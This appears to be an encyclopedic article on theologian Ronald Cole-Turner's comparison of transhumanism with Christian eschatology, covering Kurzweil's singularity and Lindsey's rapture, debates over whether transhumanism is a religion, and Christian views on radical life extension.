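# Ronald Cole-Turner on transhumanism as a quasi-religious movement

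## Cole-Turner, transhumanism and the question of religion

Ronald Cole-Turner is an American Protestant theologian who writes about what biotechnology and other new technologies mean for Christian belief. From about 2006 until he retired, much of his work dealt with transhumanism, the movement to overcome the limits of the human body and mind through technology. Transhumanists hope for much longer lives and much greater intelligence, and some expect intelligent machines to remake the universe. Observers often call this outlook "quasi-religious", sometimes as an insult. Cole-Turner finds close parallels with Christianity, regards transhumanism as partly a Christian idea in secular form, and cautiously welcomes human enhancement.

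### Career and writings

Cole-Turner studied literature at Wheaton College and then theology at Princeton Theological Seminary, where he earned his doctorate. He is an ordained minister of the United Church of Christ, a liberal Protestant denomination, and a founding member of the International Society for Science and Religion. He taught theology and ethics for 25 years at Pittsburgh Theological Seminary, a Presbyterian school. He retired at the end of the autumn 2021 semester and became professor emeritus. According to AbeBooks' short author biography, *Ronald Cole-Turner*, he now works on the spiritual significance of psychedelic drugs, the topic of Cole-Turner and Priest's *Psychedelics and Christian Faith* (2025).

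Cole-Turner came to transhumanism from genetics. In *The New Genesis* (1993), his first book on genetics, he developed a theology of genetic engineering and argued that altering DNA could have a place in God's continuing work of creation. He later co-edited *God and the Embryo*, on stem cells and cloning, and edited *Design and Destiny* (2008), on changes to human DNA that children would inherit. Pittsburgh Theological Seminary's *Professor Cole-Turner's Dedicates Career to the Intersection of Faith and Science*, a profile from his last months of teaching, dates his turn to human enhancement to around 2006. From then on he asked whether Christianity could offer a single account of humanity, from its origins to its destiny, that was faithful both to the tradition and to evolutionary science and new technology. A speaker's note from McCormick Theological Seminary's *Who Needs a Resurrection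 When We Have Technology?* summarizes the same interest as the question of where we have come from and where we are going.

The first of the main texts is *Technology and Eschatology*, a 2008 conference paper for the Metanexus Institute, an American organisation that promotes exchange between science and religion. In it, Cole-Turner compared the Christian hope of human transformation with the transhumanist one. He proposed in the abstract that theology and technology "actually need each other", and that thinking about them together might produce "a new form of technological spirituality". In 2009, he defended longevity research from a progressive Protestant standpoint in a chapter for a collection on religion and radical life extension.

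Cole-Turner's *Transhumanism and Transcendence* appeared in 2011. He wrote the opening and closing chapters and recruited eleven other scholars to write the rest, aiming to work out how theology should respond to technologies that people already use to change themselves. The contributors disagree a good deal. Michael Burdett identifies three Christian forerunners of transhumanism: Francis Bacon, the Russian philosopher Nikolai Fedorov and the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Karen Lebacqz argues from the raising of Lazarus and the deathless city in the Book of Revelation that Christians have reason to embrace enhancements that take away pain and death. Michael Spezio draws on Dietrich Bonhoeffer to object to the transhumanist project of removing emotions such as shame and guilt, but he accepts some other enhancements. Brent Waters, who had edited *God and the Embryo* with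 Cole-Turner, is among the most hostile to transhumanism. He treats it and Christianity as rival religions of salvation and accuses transhumanists of despising the body.

In his review of *Transhumanism and Transcendence* for *Christian Scholar's Review*, Kyle Hubbard wrote that most of the essays sympathize with the wish to transcend human limits but criticize how transhumanists pursue it. He thought two of the friendliest essays were among the weakest, though he allowed that this might reflect his own biases. He objected that Burdett's three thinkers are unconnected and do not make a tradition, and that Lebacqz cannot use a miracle of Christ's to argue for any particular technology. He also noted that recent Catholic theology is almost absent. His more basic complaint was that the book does not adequately explain why Christians should bother with a movement of a few thousand people. Cole-Turner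 answers in the introduction that transhumanism forces "uncomfortable questions about our deepest desires" and about the means people use to satisfy them, but Hubbard wanted more. That answer still explains much about how Cole-Turner reads transhumanists, since he is usually less interested in whether their forecasts are right than in what Christians themselves hope for.

Cole-Turner's 2012 article in the journal *Zygon* compares Kurzweil's singularity with the rapture, in which many American evangelicals believe Christ will lift believers off the earth. The abstract of *Going beyond the Human* (Cole-Turner, 2015) opens with the sentence "Transhumanism is a Christian concept," which transhumanists with Christian sympathies like to quote. His book chapter *Christian Transhumanism* (2017) develops the idea, comparing Christian and secular versions of moral and mental enhancement, individual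 immortality and the transformation of the cosmos. His 2016 article in *Interpretation*, a journal of Bible and theology, covers enhancement technologies and the Christian doctrine of last things.

The last of the books on the subject, *Christian Perspectives on Transhumanism and the Church* (2018), is a collection that Cole-Turner edited with Steve Donaldson, a computer scientist at Samford University in Alabama. They address congregations more than academics. They ask how technological enhancement differs from traditional enhancement through prayer and other spiritual practices, and whether technology helps or harms real spiritual change.

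### The transhumanist movement

Most short histories begin with the British evolutionary biologist Julian Huxley, who used the word "transhumanism" in a lecture in 1951, not in 1927 as is often repeated. The French article *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016) credits this correction to Peter Harrison and Joseph Wolyniak, who also suggest that Huxley may have taken the word from the Canadian essayist W. D. Lighthall. In 1940 Lighthall wrote of transhumanism in St Paul, meaning a human capacity to go beyond the human condition and meet God. An earlier source is Dante, who in the early fourteenth century coined the Italian verb *trasumanar* for what happens to a person in paradise. It is a guess that Huxley read Lighthall, but the religious use did come first, and Cole-Turner emphasizes this. The Christian Transhumanist Association's *Quotes on Christianity & Transhumanism* includes a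 remark in which he thanks transhumanists for "picking up a word we were not using".

Huxley wanted a name for his "evolutionary humanism", the view that humanity as a whole could deliberately surpass what it had been. Metanexus' *Engaging Transhumanism* quotes his formula, "Man remaining man, but transcending himself". Later transhumanists dropped the condition that man remain man. Many of them want people to become *posthuman*, which Nick Bostrom explains as having "vastly greater capacities than present human beings have". The means they discuss include genetic modification, regenerative medicine, implants, and "uploading", the transfer of a mind's contents from the brain to a computer.

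An organised movement took shape much later. The Critical Posthumanism Network traces modern transhumanism to a group called the Extropians in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The World Transhumanist Association, now Humanity+, followed in 1998, and ten years later it had several thousand members who disagreed about the meaning of transhumanism and its politics. Hughes (2007) reports in *H+ and Religion* that more than 1,100 members, a little under half of them from the United States, answered a survey in 2004 and 2005 about their attitudes and religious beliefs. The survey was intended partly to find ten statements by which people could tell whether they were transhumanists. One is that people have a right to use technology to extend their mental and physical capacities. Cole-Turner takes his working definition of transhumanism from Hughes, a sociologist and a leading member of the association.

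Three transhumanists matter most here, and Cole-Turner gives them very unequal attention.

Max More, a British-born philosopher, was a central figure among the Extropians. His *Principles of Extropy* set out a philosophy of continual self-improvement through reason, technology and practical optimism. From 2010 to 2020 he ran the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, which preserves the bodies of the dead at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them.

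Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher who spent much of his career at Oxford, founded the World Transhumanist Association with David Pearce and wrote its standard FAQ. He gave the movement much of its academic respectability by defending enhancement and posthuman dignity in philosophy journals. Readers outside the movement are more likely to know him for *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of machines more intelligent than people.

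Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor who built early machines that read printed text aloud. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought these ideas to a mass audience, and he became a director of engineering at Google in 2012. According to the Guardian's *God in the Machine*, he expects the curve of technological progress to turn almost vertical in 2045.

Kurzweil is the transhumanist Cole-Turner discusses at length, and the 2012 article is largely about him. Cole-Turner quotes Bostrom often but briefly, usually for a definition. The 2008 paper, for example, uses two passages from Bostrom to explain what transhumanism is, then turns to other people. Neither that paper nor the 2012 article mentions More, so any comparison between More and Cole-Turner has to rest on More's own writings. Yet Cole-Turner himself places Kurzweil somewhat on the margins of transhumanism, and the association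 says its members differ widely on how probable the singularity is. Parallels between Kurzweil and Christian prophecy may therefore not hold for a transhumanist who merely wants better medicine, even if they hold for Kurzweil.

### Some theological terms

*Eschatology* is the part of Christian doctrine about last things, including the return of Christ, the resurrection of the dead, the last judgment and the renewal of creation. It therefore includes what Cole-Turner calls, in *Technology and Eschatology*, the "final or fully realized state of humanity". A *secular eschatology* is an account of humanity's final destiny in which technology or history does what believers expect God to do. The usual example is the Marxist expectation of a classless society.

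*Apocalyptic* is a narrower term than *eschatological*. An apocalyptic believer expects a radically different age to replace the present one suddenly, often soon and often after a catastrophe. A Christian who thinks that God's kingdom grows slowly through ordinary history has an eschatology but not an apocalyptic one.

*Theosis*, or divinization, is the teaching that humans are to share in God's nature. Early Greek-speaking theologians summarized it by saying that God became human so that humans might become god, but they held that people remain creatures, distinct from God, however much they change. The doctrine has always been strongest in the Eastern churches. Western Christians have tended to think of salvation as forgiveness and moral renewal, and many of them are uneasy with the language of becoming gods.

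The *singularity* is a predicted period in which machine intelligence passes the human level and technological change becomes extremely fast. The reasoning is that if people can build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine can build a still better one, and so on, with each step taking less time than the last. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the term in 1993. He took it from physics, where the known laws break down at a singularity, because he thought forecasts of what came afterwards would break down too. Kurzweil is more willing to forecast, and expects that human life, including death, "will be irreversibly transformed".

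### Three claims in one word

People who call transhumanism quasi-religious can mean at least three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

One claim is that transhumanism descends historically from religion. Zimmerman (2008), in *The Singularity*, argues that prophets of a posthuman future draw on the Christian language of theosis, "whether wittingly or unwittingly". Sherbert (2024), in the doctoral dissertation *Transhumanism*, describes the movement as a survival of Christian ideology without its openly religious character. Cole-Turner holds a version of this view and has become more confident of it. In 2008 he wrote that the religious and technological visions are similar "perhaps" because the technological one grew up in a theological setting. In 2015 he wrote, without the "perhaps", that today's transhumanists had secularized an originally Christian promise.

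To establish that transhumanism descends from religion, someone has to show how ideas passed from one to the other. Bostrom gives it a different origin, describing it as an outgrowth of secular humanism and the Enlightenment. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) starts further back, with a desire for new capacities that he considers as old as the species, and he cites prehistoric burials and early religious writings as signs of it. On that account, religion and transhumanism both respond to the same ancient discontent, and neither needs to have come from the other. Cole-Turner could reply that the Enlightenment happened in a Christian civilisation and took over some of its hopes. That is plausible, but it is also true of nearly everything else in the modern West.

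A second claim is that transhumanism resembles religion, whether or not it descends from it. This is the easiest of the three to support. Hopkins (2005), in *Transcending the Animal*, traces both to dissatisfaction with what he calls the "animal account", a deflating description of human beings as one more kind of animal. Religious people and transhumanists both want to rise above that condition. Hopkins denies that transhumanism is a religion, and this is consistent, since two things can be alike in one important respect and differ in others. But any hope will look like heaven if it is described vaguely enough, for example as a better world to come. The comparison becomes informative only when it specifies who or what brings the change about, who benefits, and what happens to the dead.

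The third claim is that transhumanism *functions* as a religion in its adherents' lives. The Center for Bioethics and Culture's *That New Time Transhumanism Religion* (2013), written by a critic, argues bluntly that transhumanists get the kind of hope that once only faith could give, with no God to thank and no need for forgiveness. The title of Tirosh-Samuelson's *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith* states a related thesis. Evidence for this claim has to come from the adherents themselves, and it is patchy. Hughes's survey recorded which religious beliefs members professed, but a member who ticks "atheist" can still find in the movement what others find in church. Personal testimony is more direct evidence. In the Guardian essay, Meghan O'Gieblyn, who had grown up an evangelical and lost her faith, describes becoming "totally immersed" in transhumanist thought within months of reading Kurzweil,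 a striking account but only a single case.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. Many European universities descend from church schools, but few people now treat them as a religion. A football club may do for its supporters some of what a parish does without owing anything to Christian doctrine. Cole-Turner argues mainly that transhumanism resembles religion and, with growing conviction, that it descends from religion. He is much less interested in whether transhumanists use their ideas as a religion, perhaps because he studies their books rather than their lives.

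Cole-Turner's comparison raises three questions. Is transhumanism a secular eschatology, with technology in the place of God? Is radical life extension (using medicine to slow or stop ageing so that people live far longer) compatible with a faith that looks for life through death and resurrection? And what should Christians make of a posthuman future, given that their tradition already teaches that human beings will become something greater than they are?

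## Is transhumanism a secular eschatology?

Cole-Turner gave his fullest answer in his 2012 article, where he describes Kurzweil's singularity as "secular apocalyptic". He compares Kurzweil's forecast with what three bestselling American Protestants have written about the end of the world, and finds that Kurzweil has a surprising amount in common with the most conservative of the three. He does not go on to call transhumanism a religion, though some scholars do. Most transhumanists reject the label.

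### Why popular writers and not theologians

The three Protestants are Hal Lindsey, Rick Warren and Rob Bell. In *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), Lindsey and Carole C. Carlson read the Bible as a timetable for the last days. Warren, in *The Purpose Driven Life*, calls life on earth a "dress rehearsal" for eternity and thinks it futile to speculate about when Christ will return. Bell, in *Love Wins* (2011), doubts that a loving God would create billions of people only to send them to hell, and he expects heaven to arrive on a renewed earth.

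Cole-Turner chose these popular writers mainly for their reach. He thinks their combined sales may exceed 100 million, so their books give some idea of what American evangelicals believe, and those believers' votes and attitudes to science affect everyone else. Academic theology would have given him less to compare. By his account, academic theologians in the century before 1920 largely ignored the last things, and many Protestants hoped for social progress instead. In 1918 the Swiss theologian Karl Barth protested that a Christianity that is not wholly eschatology has nothing to do with Christ. In 1954 the Catholic theologian Karl Rahner was still complaining about how little his colleagues wrote on the subject. Popular writers kept expecting a radically different future, and in that respect they are closer to the first Christians than the nineteenth-century professors were.

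Cole-Turner's choice of writers affects the result. He admits that all three are at odds with most academic theology of the past hundred years, and he places Kurzweil on the margins of transhumanism, so a close likeness between Lindsey and Kurzweil is one between two unusual people. The parallels with Warren are weaker. Warren tells his readers that they are a work in progress, and Bostrom uses the same phrase about human nature. But Warren means that God is slowly improving their characters and will finish the job in heaven, while Bostrom means that people can learn to remould themselves.

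### Two timetables

Lindsey's countdown begins with the founding of Israel in 1948. The rapture comes later, almost without warning, and believers receive new bodies. Seven years of "tribulation" follow on earth. The Antichrist, a world ruler, brings peace and prosperity for the first half, but then he declares himself God and all-out war breaks out. Lindsey takes the prophets' fire and brimstone to be nuclear weapons. Christ then returns, destroys his enemies and reigns for a thousand years, during which even the reptiles stop eating meat. After a last rebellion, Christ takes apart the atoms of the galaxy and reassembles them as a new heaven and earth.

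Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs. The first four are those of matter, life, brains and technology, and in the fifth, human and machine intelligence merge. He thinks the process speeds up because each stage supplies better tools for making the next, which he calls the "law of accelerating returns". He expects people to be able to upload their minds and so continue indefinitely. After the singularity, he thinks intelligence will spread outwards from the earth, reorganising matter and energy to compute as efficiently as possible, until it saturates the universe. He puts the computing power of such a universe at about 10^60 times that of all human brains now on earth, and he can imagine intelligence then moving into other universes.

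Cole-Turner asks how far each future differs from the present. It might grow out of ordinary historical change, perhaps at a faster pace. It might move people somewhere else, by spaceship or by rapture, and leave them much as they were. Or the universe itself might be transformed. Lindsey's and Kurzweil's accounts both end with a transformed universe, which few others describe in comparable detail.

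He also finds that Lindsey and Kurzweil agree that the changes will come within a generation, that they will come in distinct stages, and that people can know the stages in advance. The last point is the most striking, because Vinge thought nobody could see past the singularity. Kurzweil describes what lies beyond it, which puts him closer to Lindsey than to Vinge.

The parallel with the rapture itself is weaker. Cole-Turner says that "transcension", an idea Kurzweil borrows from the futurist John Smart, brings Lindsey's rapture to mind. Smart speculates that advanced civilisations saturate their own region of space with intelligence and then leave for a new universe of their own making, which would explain why astronomers have found no sign of them. But in transcension a whole successful civilisation leaves, whereas Lindsey's believers escape a disaster that engulfs their neighbours. *The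 Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views* (Hughes, 2007) describes a closer match, which some people call the "Techno-Rapture". Early adopters of life extension and brain implants live long enough to upload themselves, and everyone else may be left behind.

### Dated predictions

Lindsey based his date on a saying of Jesus that has long troubled interpreters: "this generation will not pass away until all these things take place". He took "this generation" to mean the one that saw Israel become a state, counted a generation as about forty years, and concluded that everything could happen by about 1988. The rapture did not happen by then, though Lindsey had written only that it could.

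Cole-Turner sees a pattern in such failures. The first Christians expected the general resurrection within a few decades of Jesus's own. As generations died, believers revised the schedule and much else but kept their faith. He regards the move from Lindsey to the vaguer Warren and Bell as another such adjustment, and leaves open whether believers in the singularity will have to make one too.

Vinge's and Kurzweil's predicted dates are now close enough to check. In 1993 Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within about thirty years, and not later than 2030. Kurzweil wrote in 1999 that humans and machines would have merged by 2099, and in 2005 he set the singularity for 2045. Hughes says Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2029, but that is the year Kurzweil expects a machine to match human intelligence. Kurzweil keeps both the 2029 and 2045 dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

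So far these forecasts have done better than Lindsey's. By late 2026 AI systems have proved famous mathematical conjectures, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them, which is the kind of feedback Vinge had in mind. They still fall short of competent professionals in much ordinary work, and nobody has uploaded a human mind.

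Success with thinking machines would not confirm the rest of Kurzweil's timetable. Uploading minds depends on facts about brains and consciousness, and filling the universe with intelligence depends on physics and on what a superintelligence would want. Kurzweil argues from past growth, much as Lindsey argued that readers should trust the unfulfilled prophecies because earlier ones about Jesus had come true. But other people can measure the speed of a computer chip without accepting Kurzweil's interpretation of it. They can also hold forecasters to account, as Bostrom did in *Superintelligence* when he remarked that experts had been expecting human-level machines in about twenty years ever since the 1940s.

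### What brings the change about

Lindsey and Kurzweil differ most over the cause. Lindsey thinks that technology magnifies the damage sinful people do and that only God can rescue them. According to Cole-Turner, Lindsey and millions of American fundamentalists approve of technology mainly for medicine and for spreading their message. Tirosh-Samuelson, introducing the article to *Zygon*'s readers, describes evangelical writing as optimistic about technology and says it promises eternal life without a body. Neither description fits Lindsey, who promises his readers glorious new bodies that will never age. Warren and Bell think better of technology than Lindsey does, but they deny that it can save anyone, though Bell thinks people can be God's partners in renewing the world.

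In Kurzweil's account, human technology starts the process. Cole-Turner warns against overstating the contrast, because machines do the rest once they surpass people. He wonders whether anyone could still call the result "our intelligence", or whether humanity would have been only its "launch vehicle". Hughes points out that Kurzweil's growth curves continue straight through the wars and recessions of the twentieth century, as if human decisions hardly mattered. He compares this with premillennialism, the belief that Christ will return before the thousand-year kingdom and on God's schedule, whatever people do. Other believers in the singularity worry that research will stall, or that a hostile AI will arrive before a friendly one. They remind Hughes of postmillennialists, who think people have to establish the kingdom before Christ returns.

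Kurzweil also differs from Lindsey, Warren and Bell about the power at work. Their God is there from the beginning and leads the universe to an end he has chosen. Kurzweil's godlike intelligence appears only once the process has produced it, so it is "as much an effect as a cause". Cole-Turner compares it to the God of the philosophers Alfred North Whitehead and Charles Hartshorne, who develops along with the world.

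This difference seems bigger than Cole-Turner suggests. Christians can trust a promise about the future if the one who made it already exists and is able to keep it, but nobody can make promises on behalf of a mind that does not exist yet. Kurzweil is sure that the growth of intelligence will turn out well, and Cole-Turner likens his confidence to Bell's "Love Wins", but Kurzweil has only the trend to rely on. A similar trend frightened Vinge, who thought a superhuman machine would no more be our tool "than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees".

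### A new religion?

Cole-Turner offers two possible explanations for the similarities. One is that centuries of Christianity may have left Western culture permanently discontented with the present. The other, which "some might suggest", is that the technologists are inventing a new religion, with a god who comes into existence only at the end. He does not say which he prefers.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion whom Cole-Turner quotes, makes the much bolder claim in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that AI enthusiasts hold a technological faith that "directly borrows its sacred worldview from apocalyptic Judaism and Christianity". He finds the same four elements in both: a world divided in two, a feeling of alienation from it, a new world that will abolish the division, and purified bodies for the people who live there. Kurzweil fits this rather well. He contrasts intelligence with "dumb" matter,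 treats the biological body as a limitation, and offers uploaded people virtual bodies that they can change at will. But these similarities alone don't show that one worldview was borrowed from the other. Philosophers have long argued over a similar claim. Karl Löwith traced the modern belief in progress to the Christian hope of salvation, and Hans Blumenberg replied that it had developed independently.

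Tirosh-Samuelson concludes that transhumanism functions as a religion "by all measures". She points to its authoritative texts, leaders, values and story about where history is going. She also cites Amarnath Amarasingam's argument that futurology is a new religious movement, and she casts Kurzweil as the charismatic leader. Yet she divides transhumanists into those who want to enhance people now, whose outlook she calls straightforwardly secular, and those who look forward to immortality in computers. Her evidence for an eschatology comes mostly from the second group. She also expects transhumanists to develop rituals "eventually", so she concedes that transhumanism does not yet meet at least one common measure of a religion.

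Horváth and Lovász (2026), in *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, also argue that new religious movements are usually small and esoteric, which is hard to reconcile with Geraci's description of apocalyptic AI as a "technoreligion for the masses", a description Tirosh-Samuelson approves of. They prefer to ask what transhumanists experience, and they judge this by the psychologist William James's criteria for mystical experiences: they defy description, seem to reveal some truth, pass quickly, and come over people without their control.

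Horváth and Lovász's best evidence comes from the anthropologist Jon Bialecki's work on Mormon transhumanists. One woman, recalling a medical emergency during childbirth, described her gratitude and her fondness for the "beloved machines" that kept her and her son alive. The debate has mostly lacked such testimony. But a Mormon already has a religion, so her experience cannot show that transhumanism would supply one to an atheist. Horváth and Lovász claim only that transhumanism can function as a religion where it produces such experiences, and they call for more fieldwork.

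Sherbert thinks Cole-Turner draws the line between religious and secular too sharply. In his later work, Cole-Turner distinguishes a Christian transhumanism, which relies on God's grace, from a secular one devoted to self-enhancement, which he calls "profoundly different". Sherbert answers with the philosopher Jacques Derrida's view that a secularised concept is still a religious one. Derrida's example is sovereignty, which belonged first to God, then to kings who ruled in God's name, and finally to the people. But if this argument makes transhumanism religious, it makes democracy religious too, and calling transhumanism religious no longer distinguishes it from other secular movements.

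### What transhumanists say

The World Transhumanist Association describes transhumanism as "a philosophical and cultural movement, not a religion", and adds that it has no answers about the ultimate purpose of existence. In the association's FAQ, Bostrom concedes that transhumanism might serve "a few of the same functions" as religion, by giving people a sense of direction and the hope of something better. But he says transhumanists rely on reason and technology in this world, and lists very long life and godlike intelligence among "hypothetical future engineering achievements". Labrecque (2010) quotes both statements in *In Saecula Saeculorum*, a thesis on transhumanism and Catholic teaching, and takes offence at the implication that religious believers are not rational.

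More prefers to call transhumanism a "eupraxsophy", a word the humanist philosopher Paul Kurtz coined for a philosophy of life without faith, worship or the supernatural. He also dislikes talk of the singularity, because he thinks it mixes technological utopia with Christian apocalyptic. Bostrom avoids the word "singularity" for a similar reason. Both men in effect agree with Cole-Turner about Kurzweil while denying that the comparison applies to them.

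Kurzweil is less anxious to deny it. *The Singularity Is Near* includes a photograph of him holding a placard with the book's title, like a street prophet in a cartoon. In an exchange with Bill Gates in the same book, he agrees that people need a new religion, and says it has no God yet but will. He also says the universe's "destiny" is to be full of intelligence. The association's statement that transhumanists have no answers about ultimate purpose is therefore untrue of Kurzweil, the best-known of them.

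Hughes reports a different reply from the Singularity Institute, a research group that in 2007 was trying to ensure that the first superhuman AI would be friendly. Its researchers had only contempt for the comparison with religion. They argued that nuclear weapons are a real danger, unlike the fire from the sky that medieval believers expected. Hughes accepts the point but still finds the psychology similar, since people who expect a superhuman rescuer may see no reason to deal with anything else. Hughes and the researchers can both be right, because a warning can resemble a religious prophecy and still be accurate. Doctors who warn of an epidemic also foretell disaster and tell people how to be saved, and their warning can be checked only by studying the disease.

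### How much depends on the definition

Scholars who define religion by its content usually look for belief in gods or other supernatural powers. On that definition, Bostrom and More are not religious, and Kurzweil is a borderline case because his god would be a natural product of technology. Other scholars define religion by what it does for people, such as giving them a purpose or helping them face death. On that definition, transhumanism is a religion for at least some of its adherents. Steve Bridge, a former president of Alcor, the cryonics organisation that More later ran, insists that cryonics is only a technology, but he also says it belongs to a wider philosophy that fills the space in his mind that religion used to occupy.

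Labrecque uses the second kind of definition. He calls something a secular religion if it does much of what religions do but its adherents deny that it is a religion. He notes that the religion scholar David Kinsley describes modern medicine in the same way, partly because doctors depend on ritual and symbols for some of their success. If medicine counts as a religion, it is much less interesting to ask whether transhumanism does, and Labrecque ends by asking whether "secular religion" is a useful category at all. Waters, the theologian who treats transhumanism as a rival to Christianity, has no such doubts and calls it a "contending postmodern religion". A few transhumanists agree, and Gregory Jordan has urged the others to develop their own religious language.

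Whether transhumanists have a secular eschatology is an easier question, because it depends on what they expect to happen, not on how religion is defined. Kurzweil has one, and it is apocalyptic as well, since he expects the change to be sudden and soon. It is much less clear that the movement has one. Hughes lists the ten statements that drew the most agreement in the association's survey, and none of them mentions a singularity or an end of history. Most are about people's rights and whether longer lives and greater intelligence would be good. Some 93% of members expected progress to come from human effort rather than divine intervention, but that view does not imply any particular end to history. About a quarter called themselves religious or spiritual, and some of them presumably get their eschatology from a church or temple.

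## Is radical life extension compatible with Christian hope?

A transhumanist can want to live for several hundred years without having any theory of where history is going. Cole-Turner thinks Christians may want such a long life too. But he also thinks a longer life differs from the life Christians hope for, and in much of his writing on the subject he tries to keep the two distinct.

### Bostrom's dragon

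The transhumanist case is strongest in a short story by Bostrom, *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005). A dragon that nobody can kill eats a hundred thousand people a day. People have got used to it, sending the oldest first, by train every night, and their sages teach that a limited life is a blessing. The king believes that killing the dragon is technically impossible, and he has more urgent business. Eventually he changes his mind and approves a huge research programme, which produces a missile that kills the dragon after several years of work. People are then glad to have to work out what to do with an open future.

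The dragon stands for ageing. Bostrom thinks people came to praise mortality, as the sages did, because they could do nothing about it. Once research might help, that praise becomes dangerous, because it delays the research while people keep dying. He calls the search for a cure "an urgent, screaming moral imperative". He would let people choose to die, though he would regret their choice. Some object that only the rich would benefit, and he replies that governments can tax and subsidise, as they do with education.

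This is a good argument against people who defend ageing simply because it is natural. As Bostrom says, polio and intestinal parasites are natural too. It works less well against people who think ageing shapes a human life from within. Killing a dragon leaves everyone else as they were, but ending ageing would change when people have children, how long they keep their jobs and what they consider a complete life.

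Christians can't simply side with the sages, because Paul calls death "the last enemy". In *Life-Extension in Transhumanist and Christian perspectives*, Daly (2005) points out that Old Testament writers picture it as a hunter with snares or an insatiable glutton. Daly also shows that Christians were trying to delay old age long before transhumanism. In the thirteenth century, the Franciscan Roger Bacon recommended cleanliness, a sparse diet and certain medicines. Francis Bacon thought prolonging life was the noblest task of medicine. He answered the charge of impiety by comparing the body to the shoes and clothes of a traveller bound for the promised land, who can be grateful if they don't wear out on the way. Descartes had similar hopes, but in 1646 he told a friend that he had found an easier and surer method, which was not to fear death. William Alcott, a nineteenth-century American health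 reformer, went furthest, writing that if Methuselah had suffered from the infirmities of age, it was his own fault.

### The argument of *The New Genesis*

Cole-Turner's case begins with genetic engineering in general. In Daly's reconstruction, the argument of *The New Genesis* (1993) runs like this:

1. Creation is good but disordered. The earth is not yet what God intends, and genetics shows some of the ways in which human bodies go wrong. Cole-Turner thinks Christians can say this without blaming the disorder on Adam and Eve.
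2. Jesus enjoyed nature, but he also changed it by healing people. A genetic defect is therefore whatever causes a condition like the ones he healed, such as blindness, deafness, paralysis, skin disease or mental disorder. People may use technology to correct it.
3. God has not finished creating. Theologians call this *creatio continua*, continuous creation. God works through natural processes at every level, and the outcome is still open.
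4. Human work can be part of this, which is the idea of co-creation. In the second chapter of Genesis, God plants a garden and needs someone to till the ground. If God can plant a garden through a gardener, God can alter genes through a geneticist.
5. God takes part only in genetic engineering that fits God's purposes of creating and redeeming.

The list of defects does not include ageing. In the Gospels, Jesus cures the blind and raises the dead, but he never makes an old person young. Cole-Turner could reply that ageing brings on blindness, deafness and lameness, so slowing it would prevent much of what Jesus healed. That argument does not justify a life of several centuries. For that he needs the claim that people may help to open up "new dimensions of existence". The phrase could cover almost anything, because its only limit is God's purposes, and Christians disagree about what those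 are.

The American theologian Stanley Hauerwas had already called co-creation "a remarkably bad idea" in a 1983 essay on Pope John Paul II's teaching about work. Cole-Turner was himself wary of the word "co-creator" because it invites the charge of playing God.

### A debate in 2000 and a warning in 2002

Cole-Turner defended life extension at "Extended Life, Eternal Life", a conference at the University of Pennsylvania in March 2000, saying that longer lives might allow "a kind of blossoming of our humanity". Daly dates the conference to 2002, but Wasley (2000, *Extended Life, Eternal Life*) forwarded the announcement to a mailing list in February 2000, and the news report Daly cites for the remark appeared that April.

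Cole-Turner made the remark two years before he published the article *Biotechnology* (2002), yet Daly treats the remark as settling any doubt the article left. In the abstract, Cole-Turner warns that discriminatory, competitive, anxious or selfish motives may lie behind the desire for biotechnology. Daly quotes the article's harshest lines, in which Cole-Turner describes people as "offended by age and decline, unable to accept loss" and says that a technology to relieve human pain becomes one "to relieve the pain of being human". Even so, he did not want a ban on research into ageing, and he thought biotechnology could also support life "as it should be lived before God".

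The organisers of a conference in 2000 assigned Cole-Turner and the molecular biologist Lee Silver to argue that medicine should treat dying as a disease and try to cure it. Two bioethicists, Leon Kass and Daniel Callahan, argued against them. *Intimations of Immortality*, a report in the libertarian magazine Reason that is unsympathetic to Kass and Callahan, describes the theologians at the conference as "wary and anxious". Two Christian speakers, Diogenes Allen and Richard John Neuhaus, called death a blessing, partly because no earthly life can satisfy the longing for perfect love and partly because a short life makes people examine themselves. Rabbi Neil Gillman thought there was "nothing redemptive about death". Kass asked him whether Jewish tradition would approve of twenty more years of life, then forty, then a hundred, then an indefinite number, and Gillman said yes each time.

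Yet the panel of theologians and philosophers generally agreed that theology gave no reason in principle to object to a longer life. Cole-Turner's view that life extension is permissible was therefore less unusual than it sounds. He stood out for his optimism about what people might do with the extra years, though by 2002 he had qualified that optimism considerably.

Daly takes the line about "the pain of being human" as proof that Cole-Turner is anxious to protect our humanity and wants to keep the usual distinction between therapy, which restores normal health, and enhancement, which goes beyond it. The line can also be read as a complaint about what people want from technology, whether they use it for therapy or enhancement. Cole-Turner's later statements fit this second reading better. In the podcast *Ron Cole-Turner & The Theology of Transformation*, Redding and Cole-Turner (2017) discuss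 why the distinction cannot answer moral questions for us.

### Living longer and being made new

Cole-Turner returned to the subject in *More Than Human*, a 2006 Metanexus conference paper, and in his 2009 chapter on longevity research. The account of both below comes from Labrecque's thesis, which summarises and quotes them.

In the 2006 paper, Cole-Turner relied on Basil of Caesarea, a fourth-century bishop who counted medicine among God's gifts, along with farming and weaving. Basil thought a sick person should call the doctor and go on hoping in God, just as a passenger trusts the helmsman and still prays for a safe voyage. Cole-Turner likewise thought that technology might be an instrument of redemption, so long as nobody relied on it to save them. He had come to think that neither "playing God" nor "co-creation" was much help in practical ethics. Christian bioethicists had argued mostly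 about creation, and he wanted them to judge transhumanism by their eschatology. In *The New Genesis* he had asked whether people may alter nature, but in this paper he asked what they hope to gain by it.

Cole-Turner found no simple verdict on long life in the Bible. Methuselah lives for nearly a thousand years. King Hezekiah, mortally ill, prays and receives fifteen more years, so extra years can be a gift. Jesus brings Lazarus back from the dead, but to an ordinary life, and he will have to die again. Cole-Turner distinguishes this from resurrection, which he describes as "transformation, glorification, and exaltation", in which a person's identity survives but "the material basis is changed in ways that cannot be described". A drug that stopped ageing would keep the present body going until an accident or a new disease ended it, whereas God gives resurrection after death.

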